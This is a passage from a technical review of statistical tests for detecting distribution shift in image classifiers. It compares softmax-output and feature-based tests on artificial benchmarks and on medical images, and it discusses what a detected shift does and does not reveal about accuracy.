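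In an extreme case, every true diagnosis in the clinic could flip while the X-rays stayed the same. The classifier's accuracy would drop from 94.5% to 5.5%, but a valid test at the 0.05 level would still raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. More X-rays, a better kernel or a larger network would make no difference.

Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, which can trigger an alarm. Suppose a hospital adopts new diagnostic guidelines in the same month that it starts screening younger patients. A test may detect the change in patients, but it would give the same result if the guidelines hadn't changed. To find out whether the diagnoses have changed, the hospital needs labels for some of the new patients or outside information, such as the text of the guidelines.

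## Results on benchmarks with artificial shifts

To measure how often a test detects shifts, researchers need data that they know have shifted, and the easiest way to get them is to alter a standard image dataset, for example by adding noise or removing a class. In most experiments on such data, KS tests on softmax outputs detected more shifts than tests on raw pixels, but the results depended heavily on the kind of alteration.

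### The 2019 comparison

Most later work builds on an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) on each of two ten-class datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept 10,000 validation images as source data and altered only the test images. Then they drew between 10 and 10,000 test images and ran each method at a significance level of 0.05.

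They compared the raw pixels with seven shorter representations:

- **Principal component analysis** keeps the 32 directions in which the training images vary most.
- **Sparse random projection** computes 32 random weighted sums of the pixels, with most weights set to zero.
- **A trained autoencoder** is a network that has learned to compress an image into 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them.
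- **An untrained autoencoder** does the compression with random weights.
- **Softmax outputs** and **hard predictions** both come from the ResNet-18.
- **A domain classifier** is a second ResNet-18, trained on half of the source and new images to tell the two apart. A shift counts as detected if its accuracy on the other half differs significantly from 50%.

They ran a chi-squared test on the hard predictions. For the raw pixels and the other vectors, they tried separate KS tests with Bonferroni correction and a single MMD test.

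Of the ten alterations, three added random noise and three combined rotation, translation and zoom, in both cases at increasing strength. One made the images adversarial by changing the pixels slightly to mislead the classifier. Another removed images of class 0. The last two combined medium-strength image changes with a change in class frequencies, one by removing images of class 0 and the other by keeping only those images. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each of these versions ran on five random splits of each of the two datasets. Each detection rate below therefore covers 300 runs, 30 per alteration.

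| Representation | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | KS | 47% | **70%** | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Hard predictions | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |

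With 1,000 new images, KS tests on the softmax outputs beat every other method by at least nine percentage points. The lead was smaller with 10,000 images, when KS tests on the untrained autoencoder reached 77%. The domain classifier did badly with few images, probably because half of them were used to train it and only the rest were left to test for a shift.

At 1,000 images, the detection rate was 24 percentage points higher with softmax outputs than with hard predictions, which shows how much useful information the exact probabilities contain. The choice of test mattered almost as much, since MMD on the same softmax outputs detected only 50% of the shifts.

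### Detection rates by type of shift

The 70% is an average over ten very different rates. For KS tests on softmax outputs, the individual rates were:

| Alteration | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small image changes | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium image changes | 67% | 90% | 100% |
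| Large image changes | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial images | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Removal of class 0 | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium image changes, removal of class 0 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium image changes, only class 0 left | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For small noise, the 10% alarm rate is 3 alarms in 30 runs. If the false alarm rate is 5% and the runs are independent, three or more false alarms would occur about 19% of the time. There is therefore little evidence that the test detected the small noise, even with 10,000 images.

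The detection rate also rose with the share of altered images. With 1,000 new images, it was 54% when 10% of the relevant images were altered, 72% when half were and 84% when all were.

The average detection rate depends on which alterations the researchers include. The test always detected the two combined alterations at 1,000 images, and without them the average would fall from 70% to about 63%. Users can expect a lower rate if their data mostly shift in subtle ways, and a higher one if they mainly worry about broken cameras.

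### Why removing a class is hard to detect

When images of one class were removed at random, the BBSD test detected the shift in only 40% of runs with 1,000 new images. This is a pure label shift, the case in which BBSD should work in theory. The theory guarantees that the distribution of outputs changes, but not that the change is large enough to detect with a given number of images.

Class 0 makes up about 10% of the images. If its share falls to s, the probability of any set of outputs can change by at most 0.10 − s, however good the classifier is, so the true KS gap cannot exceed 0.10 − s.

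| Images of class 0 removed | New share of class 0 | Largest possible KS gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.009 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.047 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.100 |

With ten classes, 10,000 reference images and 1,000 new ones, the gap needed for an alarm is about 0.057 (0.077 with only 1,000 reference images). Only removing the class completely can produce a true gap above this threshold, so we expect a detection rate of roughly a third, plus a few alarms due to chance. With 10,000 new images, the threshold falls to about 0.024. Removing half of the class is then also enough, and the expected rate rises to about two thirds. These estimates are close to the reported 40% and 70%.

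Detecting the removal of 10% of class 0 would take far more data than the benchmark has. Even with a perfect classifier, the expected gap reaches the threshold only with about 72,000 images on each side.

### Tests on pixels and adversarial images

Rabanser and colleagues generated adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They told the paper's reviewers that tests run directly on the images were the most effective against these attacks. Their published breakdown by type of shift can't confirm or refute this, because it covers only KS tests on softmax outputs (83% with 1,000 images) and MMD on the untrained autoencoder (40%).

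A 2026 rerun in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* suggests the opposite. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections never detected the attack, and MMD on raw pixels detected it 7% of the time. Even if these tests had detected every attack on MNIST, their average over the two datasets would have been at most 54%, well below the 83% for softmax outputs. The attacks in the two experiments may have differed in strength, but a plausible reason for the result is that the attack is designed to change the classifier's output and barely changes the distribution of individual pixel values.

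### What the rerun confirmed

The rerun covered three of the methods: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD on raw pixels. Its detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 0.030 to 0.053, depending on the method. The rerun did not include softmax outputs, so it supports the figures for the competing methods but not the 70% for BBSD.

It also reports the two datasets separately, showing large differences that could not be seen in the original averages. When both the images and the class frequencies changed, all three methods detected the shift every time on MNIST but only about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, again with 1,000 images.

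Its results for class removal are less favourable to BBSD. MMD on raw pixels detected the shift 60% of the time on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The average, about 43%, is similar to the original 40% for softmax outputs. Each average comes from only 30 runs, too few to show which method is better, but BBSD has no apparent advantage here. Lipton and colleagues did find an advantage on MNIST in 2018, but they compared BBSD with a faster, less powerful kernel test.

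Both versions of the benchmark draw the source and new images at random from the same collection and then alter some of them, so apart from the alteration, the two samples differ only by chance. In a real clinic, patients, staff and equipment also vary slightly from one ordinary month to another. The benchmark cannot show how often such harmless differences would raise an alarm. It also does not include related images, such as several from one patient.

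### ImageNet and a test based on confidence

The 2019 networks classified small images into ten classes. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. They tested three pretrained networks: ResNet50, the small MobileNetV3-S, and ViT-T, a small vision transformer. In each of 15 random splits of the 50,000 validation images, they used 49,000 as the source sample and altered the other 1,000.

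The artificial shifts were noise, rotation, zooming out and two kinds of adversarial attack. The benchmarks also included two existing collections of unusual photographs. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-A contains images that classifiers tend to get wrong.

They compared existing tests with their own method, coverage-based detection, which reduces each softmax output to a confidence score of one minus its entropy. It works as follows:

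1. Choose ten target shares between 10% and 100%, leaving out 100% itself.
2. For each target share, find a confidence threshold that at least this share of source images should exceed, with 99% confidence.
3. Count how many images in the new batch exceed each threshold.
4. Add up the shortfalls and test whether their average is greater than zero.

For example, if 40% of source images exceed a certain confidence but only 25% of the new images do, that threshold contributes a shortfall of 15 percentage points. In one batch of 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, there was no shortfall at the threshold that 90% of source images exceed, and the largest shortfall was at the threshold that about 40% exceed. Most of the unfamiliar images therefore passed the lowest threshold, but fewer than expected reached the higher confidence that is common on ordinary photographs.

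The main measure in the comparison is the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a shifted batch a more suspicious score than an unshifted one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. These are the results for ResNet50, averaged over the alterations:

| Method | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detection | 78% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| KS on softmax outputs | 61% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
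| MMD on softmax outputs | 54% | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| KS on features | 72% | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| MMD on features | 75% | 87% | 83% | 83% |
| t-test on entropy | 64% | 74% | 80% | 90% |

KS tests on softmax outputs again did better than MMD on the same outputs, although this comparison favours KS somewhat because MMD used only 1,000 source images. Coverage-based detection did best on small batches. The difference was largest with ViT-T, where coverage-based detection had an AUROC of 89% with ten images, compared with 62% for KS on softmax outputs.

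Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report the percentage of shifted batches that pass as normal when 95% of unshifted batches pass. Subtracting this from 100% gives the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. With ResNet50 and batches of 100 images, the detection rate was 71% for KS on softmax outputs and 80% for coverage-based detection. With batches of 1,000 images, it was about 99% for both. These figures are rough because 15 splits give few unshifted batches for setting the threshold.

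Detecting some mild shifts reliably took several hundred images. When images were zoomed out to 90%, which lowered ResNet50's accuracy by less than two points, KS on softmax outputs had an AUROC of 71% with 100 images and 100% with 500. Coverage-based detection had AUROCs of 72% and 94%, so its advantage on small batches did not carry over to larger ones.

The choice of shifts also favours the coverage-based method. None of them is a pure label shift, which a test on entropy alone can miss. The main version of the method tests only for a loss of confidence. An appendix describes a version that also detects unusually high confidence, but none of the experiments produced it.

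Its p-values are also probably too small, because the t-test treats the ten threshold results for each image as separate observations. These results are related, since an image that exceeds one threshold also exceeds all the lower ones. By a rough calculation, this would raise the false alarm rate for batches of 100 images from the intended 5% to about 20%. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it depends only on how the batches rank. A user could avoid the problem by using unshifted batches to set the alarm threshold.

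### Run time

The coverage-based method stores only ten thresholds and their bounds, so its run time does not depend on the size of the source sample. With a million simulated source images and ten new ones, Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per decision, compared with 97 seconds for KS tests on softmax outputs.

Most of those 97 seconds are avoidable. The KS implementation processes the whole source sample for every decision, but as Sun and Lampert pointed out, software can sort the reference outputs once in advance. It then only has to look up where each new value falls among them. For ten images and 1,000 classes, this takes 10,000 lookups of about 20 steps each, which is little work for a computer.

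A million reference images would also bring little benefit. With 1,000 new images, going from 10,000 reference images to a million lowers the KS threshold by only about 5%. The increase in storage matters more, since a million softmax outputs with 1,000 classes contain a billion numbers.

### Features summarised by class

On ImageNet, KS tests on the features before the final layer did worse than KS tests on softmax outputs once batches had 50 images or more. Arnal and colleagues found the opposite with their own summary of the features, which gives one distance per class. Averaged over all their datasets, types of alteration and strengths, the detection rates were:

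| Images in each sample | Class distances from features | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 4% |
| 50 | 28% | 16% |
| 100 | 41% | 25% |
| 200 | 55% | 35% |
| 500 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 59% |

With 200 images, the class distances reached a detection rate that the softmax outputs reached only with somewhere between 500 and 1,000.

How the features are summarised therefore seems to matter as much as whether they are used. A shift may change each feature only slightly, while a distance to the average image of a class adds up many small changes. This is a more likely reason for the poor result on ImageNet than the stricter Bonferroni correction, because testing ResNet50's 2,048 features instead of 1,000 class probabilities raises the KS threshold by only about 3%.

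The absolute rates in the table mean little because Arnal and colleagues chose alterations that ranged from almost undetectable to very easy to detect. For each dataset, they also used a single trained network and drew every sample from the same test images. The margins of error, at most 0.1 percentage points for these averages, therefore account for random variation in sampling but not for differences between trained networks.

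### Aerial photographs from different collections

Researchers can create a shift by training a classifier on one image collection and testing it on another, instead of altering images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced, keeping only the classes that the collections share. The shift lowered accuracy. For example, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 98.2% of held-out RESISC45 images and 84.4% of UCMerced images.

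Eight detectors from two open-source libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML, were run on batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with larger batches. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, already had high detection rates with 16 images. NannyML's test based on the Hellinger distance had low detection rates on small batches.

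These tests used the features just before the classification layer, so the results don't measure how well BBSD works. They are also hard to interpret without false alarm rates, which the main results leave out. A detector that raised an alarm on every batch would detect 100% of the shifted ones.

Almansour and Tonguz also used the highest softmax probability to judge single images, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, this gave an AUROC of 0.724. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 83% of the shifted ones, so this is a poor way to detect single shifted images.

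The same probabilities could still detect the shift well in a batch of images. An AUROC of 0.724 is possible only if the true KS gap is at least 0.257. With a very large reference set and 64 new images, a single KS test at the 0.05 level detects a shift when the observed gap exceeds about 0.17, so it would detect this shift roughly 90% of the time or more. This calculation assumes that the measured AUROC is accurate and that the images are independent.

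### A test on tabular data

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* also uses a table of 137.5 million rows from the system that ranks product collections at the online retailer Trendyol. The table has no column for actual outcomes, so the researchers made an artificial yes-or-no label from two measures of product similarity. They then changed the rule for the label partway through the data and left every other column unchanged. Their tests compared 11 columns at once, including this label.

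KS tests on the individual columns flagged every batch, whether or not the label rule had changed. Some columns contained identifiers, and the reference and new samples came from different positions in the table, so these columns always differed. This difference would not affect the outputs of a classifier that ignores identifiers.

A faster version of MMD worked better. It approximates the kernel with 200 random features, so its computation grows linearly with the number of rows. For strong shifts, which flipped between 5% and 10% of all labels, it flagged 80.4% of the affected batches and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It became unreliable when the shift flipped fewer than 0.6% of labels.

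These rates do not apply to BBSD, even though a classifier's prediction could replace the label column. The experiment changed the label but not the inputs, and no test on a fixed classifier's outputs can detect such a concept shift.

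## Results on medical images with realistic shifts

In most benchmarks so far, researchers created shifts by adding noise to images or removing a class. In studies on medical images, they usually choose which real images go into the new sample, for example by including fewer women or more scans from one machine. In the largest comparison of this kind, tests on softmax outputs reliably detected changes in disease prevalence but often missed changes in patients or equipment. Tests on suitable image features reliably detected those changes but often missed changes in prevalence.

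### Simulating a shift with real patients

Roschewitz and colleagues used two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA and PadChest), one of mammograms (EMBED) and a combination of three collections of retinal photographs. The classifier for each was a ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18. They trained the X-ray classifiers to detect pneumonia, the mammogram classifier to sort images into four classes of breast density, and the retinal classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes.

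They drew the new images from test data, changing the mix of patients or scanners. In PadChest, for example, they raised the share of pneumonia cases from 4% to 20%, or lowered the share of women from 51% to 25%. For the retinal photographs, they varied the mix of three collections from India, France and the US. The images in these collections range from high-quality scans to phone pictures. They repeated each setting 200 times, so the detection rates have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

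They compared the standard BBSD procedure with an MMD permutation test on features. The features came from the last layer of one of five networks, or encoders:

- a network with random weights
- a network trained with labels on ImageNet
- the task classifier itself
- a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet
- a self-supervised network trained on the same kind of medical image

A self-supervised network learns without labels. The method used here, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to recognise which copies come from the same image. The experiments on retinal photographs also used a sixth encoder, RetFound, which had been trained to fill in hidden parts of retinal images.

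### Which test detected which shift

In their reply to reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues reported these detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 new images. The features come from the self-supervised ImageNet encoder.

| Change | KS on softmax outputs | MMD on features |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women fall from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| One scanner's share falls from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

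Across both X-ray collections, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the sex shifts, which is no better than the 5% false alarm rate. On mammograms with 250 new exams, it detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while every feature test except the one with random weights detected at least 80%. The 25% probably overstates the output test's sensitivity, because its false alarm rate on mammograms was above 5%, probably because the KS test counted the four similar images of each exam as independent.

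A short calculation shows why the test responds differently to shifts in prevalence and sex. If the share of women changes by 26 percentage points and nothing else changes, the true KS gap is 0.26 times the KS gap between the outputs for women and men. With 2,000 reference images, 1,000 new ones and a correction for two classes, the detection threshold is about 0.057. The gap between women and men would therefore have to be about 0.22 for the true gap to reach the threshold. If both sexes have pneumonia about equally often, a good classifier should produce a smaller gap between them than that.

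For the change in prevalence, the relevant gap is between sick and healthy patients. It only has to exceed 0.057 / 0.16, or about 0.36, which a useful classifier can easily achieve.

By the same reasoning, the 75% for scanners looks surprisingly high. The scanner's share changed by only 17 points, so the outputs for the two scanners must have differed by roughly a third. Perhaps the classifier responds to the scanner itself, or the hospital used the two machines for different kinds of patients. In the second case, changing the mix of scanners may also have changed the prevalence of pneumonia.

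Some of these shifts are easier to detect from patient records than from images. If the hospital records each patient's sex, comparing proportions would almost always detect a fall in one sex's share from 51% to 25% with only 100 new patients. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend such records as a supplement, but note that they reveal changes only in the attributes someone thought to monitor, and cannot reveal a change in prevalence when there are no diagnoses yet.

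### Why self-supervised features worked better

Whether MMD detected a shift depended on which features it used. When the share of women in RSNA fell from 44% to 25%, MMD failed to detect the shift with features from either the task classifier or the network trained with ImageNet labels, even on large samples. Using self-supervised features, it detected 85% of the sex shifts on average with 250 new images and all of them with 1,000.

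Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to what each network learns. A pneumonia classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it find pneumonia, so its features may lose information about sex or scanner well before the final layer. SimCLR is instead trained to match altered copies of the same X-ray, so it can use anything that distinguishes one X-ray from another, including body shape and the texture that a scanner leaves on the image.

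This also suggests why the same features were worse for detecting prevalence shifts. Pneumonia is only one of many ways in which X-rays differ, so MMD has to detect a change in a few directions among many irrelevant ones. The feature tests detected less than half of the prevalence shifts on average over the datasets.

The encoder did not need to be trained on medical images. On PadChest and EMBED, the self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes detected shifts better than the medical one, especially with subtle shifts and small samples. A hospital could therefore use a network that is already available.

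One reviewer asked whether self-supervised features might leave out some image characteristics altogether. The reply that every self-supervised encoder had beaten the supervised ones on covariate shifts doesn't rule this out. SimCLR trains a network to ignore whatever changes when training images are randomly altered. If the alterations change contrast, a new scanner that mainly affects contrast could be hard to detect.

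### Testing outputs and features together

Because the two tests fail on different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them using the Bonferroni correction described earlier, with self-supervised features for the MMD test. On the three PadChest shifts in the table above, the combined detector's average detection rate was close to 100%, compared with 60% for outputs alone and 88% for features alone. With 1,000 new images, it detected nearly every shift in every dataset more than 80% of the time.

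The added correction reduces sensitivity only slightly. In a two-class task, it raises the KS threshold by less than 5%, which about 9% more images in each sample would offset. Arnal and colleagues gained little by testing outputs and features together, but they added one feature test per class and took their features from the task classifier.

The combined detector wasn't the best in every setting. The output test alone is the better choice when the user knows that only the prevalence can change. Users usually don't know this in advance, so the average over different shifts is the fairer comparison.

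### Identifying the type of shift

An alarm from the combined detector still does not identify what has changed, and the right correction depends on the type of shift. If a new scanner causes more false positives but the hospital corrects for a rise in prevalence, the classifier's probabilities may become less accurate.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which needs a reference set with labels but no labels for the new data:

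1. Run the combined detector, and stop if there is no alarm.
2. Estimate the new class frequencies from the outputs, assuming label shift.
3. Resample the reference set so that its classes have these frequencies.
4. Compare the features of the new images with those of the resampled reference set. If they no longer differ significantly, report label shift.
5. If they still differ, test the outputs too. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both label shift and covariate shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

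Step 4 works because label shift keeps p(x | y) fixed. If 20% of the new patients have pneumonia and nothing else has changed, then a reference set with 20% pneumonia has the same distribution of images as the new data. (The preprint mistakenly defines label shift as keeping p(y | x) fixed. The conference version has the correct definition.)

For step 2, they use a method called class probability matching. As shown earlier, if the softmax outputs f_j(x) are accurate on source data, label shift makes an input more or less common by the factor Σ_j w_j f_j(x), where w_j is again the frequency ratio for class j. Dividing by this factor undoes the shift, so the average probability of each class should return to its source frequency:

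p(y = i) = average over new inputs of f_i(x) / Σ_j w_j f_j(x)

The method chooses the ratios w_j that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides across all classes. It then multiplies each ratio by the source frequency of its class to estimate the new frequency.

The table shows how often the procedure gave the right answer. For mammograms, the 500-image rows use results from 250 exams (1,000 images).

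| True shift | New images | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 85% | 91% |
| Label shift | 1,000 | 95% | not reported |
| Scanner or site | 500 | 89% | 87% (including sex) |
| Label and covariate shift | 500 | not reported | 75% |
| Label and covariate shift | 1,000 | 85% | not reported |

The conference version covers fewer datasets, so small differences between the columns mean little. The preprint says that 500 new images are enough for an accuracy above 80% on all shifts and datasets, but this is too optimistic for mixed shifts. Even with 1,000 images, the average accuracy on PadChest was 75% when sex and prevalence changed together and 77% when scanner and prevalence changed together. On the retinal photographs, it was 100%.

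### When the identification can go wrong

Step 4 treats a non-significant difference as no difference. With few images, the feature test may miss a real change of scanner, and the procedure then reports label shift alone. Resampling can make this worse. A reference set of 2,000 X-rays with 4% pneumonia contains only about 80 pneumonia cases. To raise that share to 20%, the user must repeat each case about five times or shrink the whole set to 400 images. Repeated images are not independent, and a smaller set reduces the test's power.

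Step 5 has a more basic problem, because step 2 chooses the class frequencies that best explain the outputs. In the earlier clinic example, false positives from a new X-ray machine raised the two-class formula's prevalence estimate from 10% to 20%. A reference set resampled to 20% pneumonia has the same share of flagged patients as the new data, so the hard predictions no longer differ, but the features still do because of the new machine. If the softmax outputs match as well, the procedure reports a mixed shift although the prevalence hasn't changed.

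The full softmax distribution can prevent this mistake if false positives get less extreme probabilities than real cases. Adding features doesn't prevent it, because features only show that the images have changed. A reviewer had raised the same general doubt, that a change in the outputs might reflect either new class frequencies or a model that performs poorly on new data. The high accuracy on scanner shifts suggests that the mistake was uncommon in these datasets. The sex shifts were easier for step 5 because they barely changed the outputs.

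The opposite mistake is also possible. If a fall in prevalence and a rise in false positives cancel out, the outputs don't differ before resampling, and the procedure reports only covariate shift.

The label "covariate shift" also covers more than its strict definition, which requires p(y | x) to stay fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that different imaging equipment can represent the same disease differently, which changes p(x | y) and may not keep p(y | x) fixed. A "covariate shift" result is therefore more safely read as "something other than the class frequencies has changed". The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from new patients, and none of the experiments applied a correction afterwards to test whether identifying the shift had helped.

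### When outputs matched or beat features

An earlier study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), seems to contradict these results. It used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and a ResNet-50 that graded diabetic retinopathy in five classes, and it compared the standard BBSD procedure with a domain classifier and with MMD. For each shift, the new sample contained only one subgroup, such as women or patients who also had another eye disease.

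The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 images from each side for training and another 500 from each side for testing, it always detected the shifts to lower-quality images and to patients with other eye diseases. The output test and MMD also always detected the shift to other eye diseases, and the output test needed only 100 images to do so. MMD detected only 42% of the shifts to lower-quality images after training on 1,000 images, but it always detected shifts to White, African or Asian patients. Koch and colleagues say that the output test had lower power for most types of shift, so their results don't show that it is generally better than MMD.

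The poor result for MMD on image quality probably comes from its encoder. Koch and colleagues trained a network for the MMD kernel on the source and new images for each shift. They shrank the photographs from 512 × 512 to 96 × 96 pixels because the calculation otherwise needed too much memory. But a domain classifier given the same small photographs still detected 98% of the quality shifts, so the size was not the main problem. They suspect the kernel is harder to train well. A fixed self-supervised encoder doesn't need this training because it has already learned its features from a large collection. Neither study tried both kinds of encoder on the same shifts, so this explanation is untested.

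The remaining differences are explained by the type of shift. The classifier can mistake other eye diseases for retinopathy. Its sensitivity for cases that need referral was 82% in patients with other eye diseases and 58% in patients without them, so its outputs changed with the patients. A shift in patients' sex had no such effect, and the output test missed it, as it did on chest X-rays. Even the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect 79% of the sex shifts. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, though they often can from a chest X-ray.

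Roschewitz and colleagues left out domain classifiers because the user has to train a new one for every batch. A domain classifier may also miss most shifts if its network is small. With 200 test images, a ResNet-50 detected 96% of the quality shifts, while a network with four convolutional layers detected only 13%.

Classifier outputs also did well in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), a study of 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The study compared the classifier's probabilities for each of 14 findings, 512 features from an autoencoder, and a combination of the two. It used MMD for all three, so the choice of test can't explain any difference between them. The outputs were nearly as sensitive as the combination, which was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder features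 alone.

A likely reason is that 14 findings describe much more of an X-ray than a single probability of pneumonia does. Many findings also become more common with age or in patients admitted to hospital, so a change in the patients changes the outputs. The autoencoder may also have produced weaker features than the self-supervised encoders, but Kore and colleagues did not compare them.

### How much the mix of patients has to change

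Kore and colleagues also measured how large a change in the patients had to be for it to be detected. They replaced between 5% and 50% of the new sample with patients from one group and left the rest unchanged. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% replacement by patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, the replacement had to reach 30%.

These percentages overstate the change for common groups. If a group makes up a fraction s of the patients and the researchers replace a fraction e of the sample with patients from that group, the group's share rises by e(1 − s). Patients over 65 made up 62% of the original sample, so replacing 30% raised their share by 11.4 percentage points.

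In the retinal study, a new sample of only Latin American patients was much harder to detect than one of only Asian patients, for the same arithmetic reason. Latin Americans already made up 69% of the source data, so their share rose by 31 points, compared with 94 points for Asian patients. MMD and the output test both missed the Latin American shift, but the domain classifier detected it almost every time after training on 2,000 images.

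Detection also depends on more than the change in a group's share. Replacing 5% of the sample with young patients was enough for detection, though it raised their share by only 4.7 points, while patients over 65 needed a rise of 11.4 points. This is presumably because young patients' X-rays differ more from the average. Hospital inpatients were also easier to detect than outpatients, although inpatients already made up 57% of the sample and outpatients only 19%. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences, and they warn that a test may protect some groups of patients better than others.

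Sample size also affected detection. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when images of men replaced 50% of the images. With 4,000 in each, it fell below 0.05 at 40% replacement. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one can need months.

### A new disease and new hospitals

The Mississauga data also contain a real shift, which began when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. A previously uncommon pattern in the lungs became frequent, and fewer people came to hospital with other diseases. Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended. The combined test on features and outputs detected both the start and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because the later window needs enough new images before the test can find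 a difference. The result doesn't show whether the test responded to the new disease or to the drop in patients with other diseases.

More drastic changes are easier to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of monitoring with 100 images a day. The monitoring detected a change from adults' to children's chest X-rays, and one from an American collection to the Spanish collection PadChest. Detecting such changes is weak evidence that a test would detect a modest change in the mix of patients.

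*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied a model that classifies patches of tissue images as tumour or normal. The reference data came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new data came from two others, each with a different scanner. In batches of 5,000 patches, the MMD between the new and reference features was about 25 times its value for batches drawn from the reference data. That ratio depends on the batch size, because the value without a shift shrinks as batches grow. The baseline also pooled the three reference hospitals, so it doesn't show how much one ordinary hospital differs from another.

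The outputs changed at both new hospitals. At the first, the predicted tumour probabilities moved towards 0.5 for both tumour and normal patches, and the model's AUROC for telling them apart fell by about 0.25. At the second, the two groups became easier to separate, and the AUROC rose slightly. Yet the second hospital was about twice as far from the reference data as the first when measured by Mahalanobis distance, another measure of distance between features.

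## What an alarm says about accuracy

An alarm is evidence that the classifier's outputs have changed, but the classifier's accuracy may have fallen a lot, a little or not at all. In the clinic where the share of flagged patients rose from 13.5% to 22%, the whole increase could have come from either a doubling of pneumonia cases or more false positives caused by a new X-ray machine.

| Situation | Accuracy | Flagged patients who have pneumonia | Patients whose pneumonia is missed |
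|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 94.5% | 67% | 1% |
| Pneumonia doubles | 94.0% | 82% | 2% |
| More false positives | 86.0% | 41% | 1% |

If pneumonia has become twice as common, accuracy hardly changes and a flagged patient is more likely to have it. But the classifier also misses twice as many sick patients, so whether the shift is harmful depends on which errors matter most to the clinic. The p-value can't distinguish the two cases, because the flagged share is 22% in both.

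Teams that monitor inputs face the same problem. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of engineering practice which observed that drift in a model's inputs correlates only weakly with its loss of performance.

### Two alarms without harm

The COIL-100 dataset shows 100 objects, each photographed from many angles. Rabanser and colleagues used views from 0° to 175° as source data and views from 180° to 355° as new data. Their tests detected this shift, and correctly found none when both sets contained a random mix of angles. Yet the rotation did not harm the classifier's performance, so withdrawing the classifier after this alarm would have had no benefit.

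The other alarm came from the original split of MNIST into training and test images, which most users treat as random. Many of the test images that a domain classifier scored as most unusual were 6s. On average, the 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the pixels of the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues chose the 6s because they stood out, which makes a low p-value more likely, but even multiplied by ten to allow for the ten digits, the p-value is far below the threshold. The difference is therefore real, but Rabanser and colleagues judged it harmless.

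They based this judgement on a check that needs some labels:

1. Train a domain classifier on source and new images.
2. Select the new images that it assigns to the new data with the most confidence.
3. Obtain the true labels of these images.
4. Compare the original classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on source data.

They report that this approximated the accuracy on new data well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 9.5 points with 10.

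The selected images are also not a random sample. Suppose a shift alters 10% of the images and the classifier gets half of those wrong. Accuracy on the selected images might then be 50%, although overall accuracy has fallen by at most five points. Checking the selected images is more useful for finding the worst affected images than for estimating overall accuracy.

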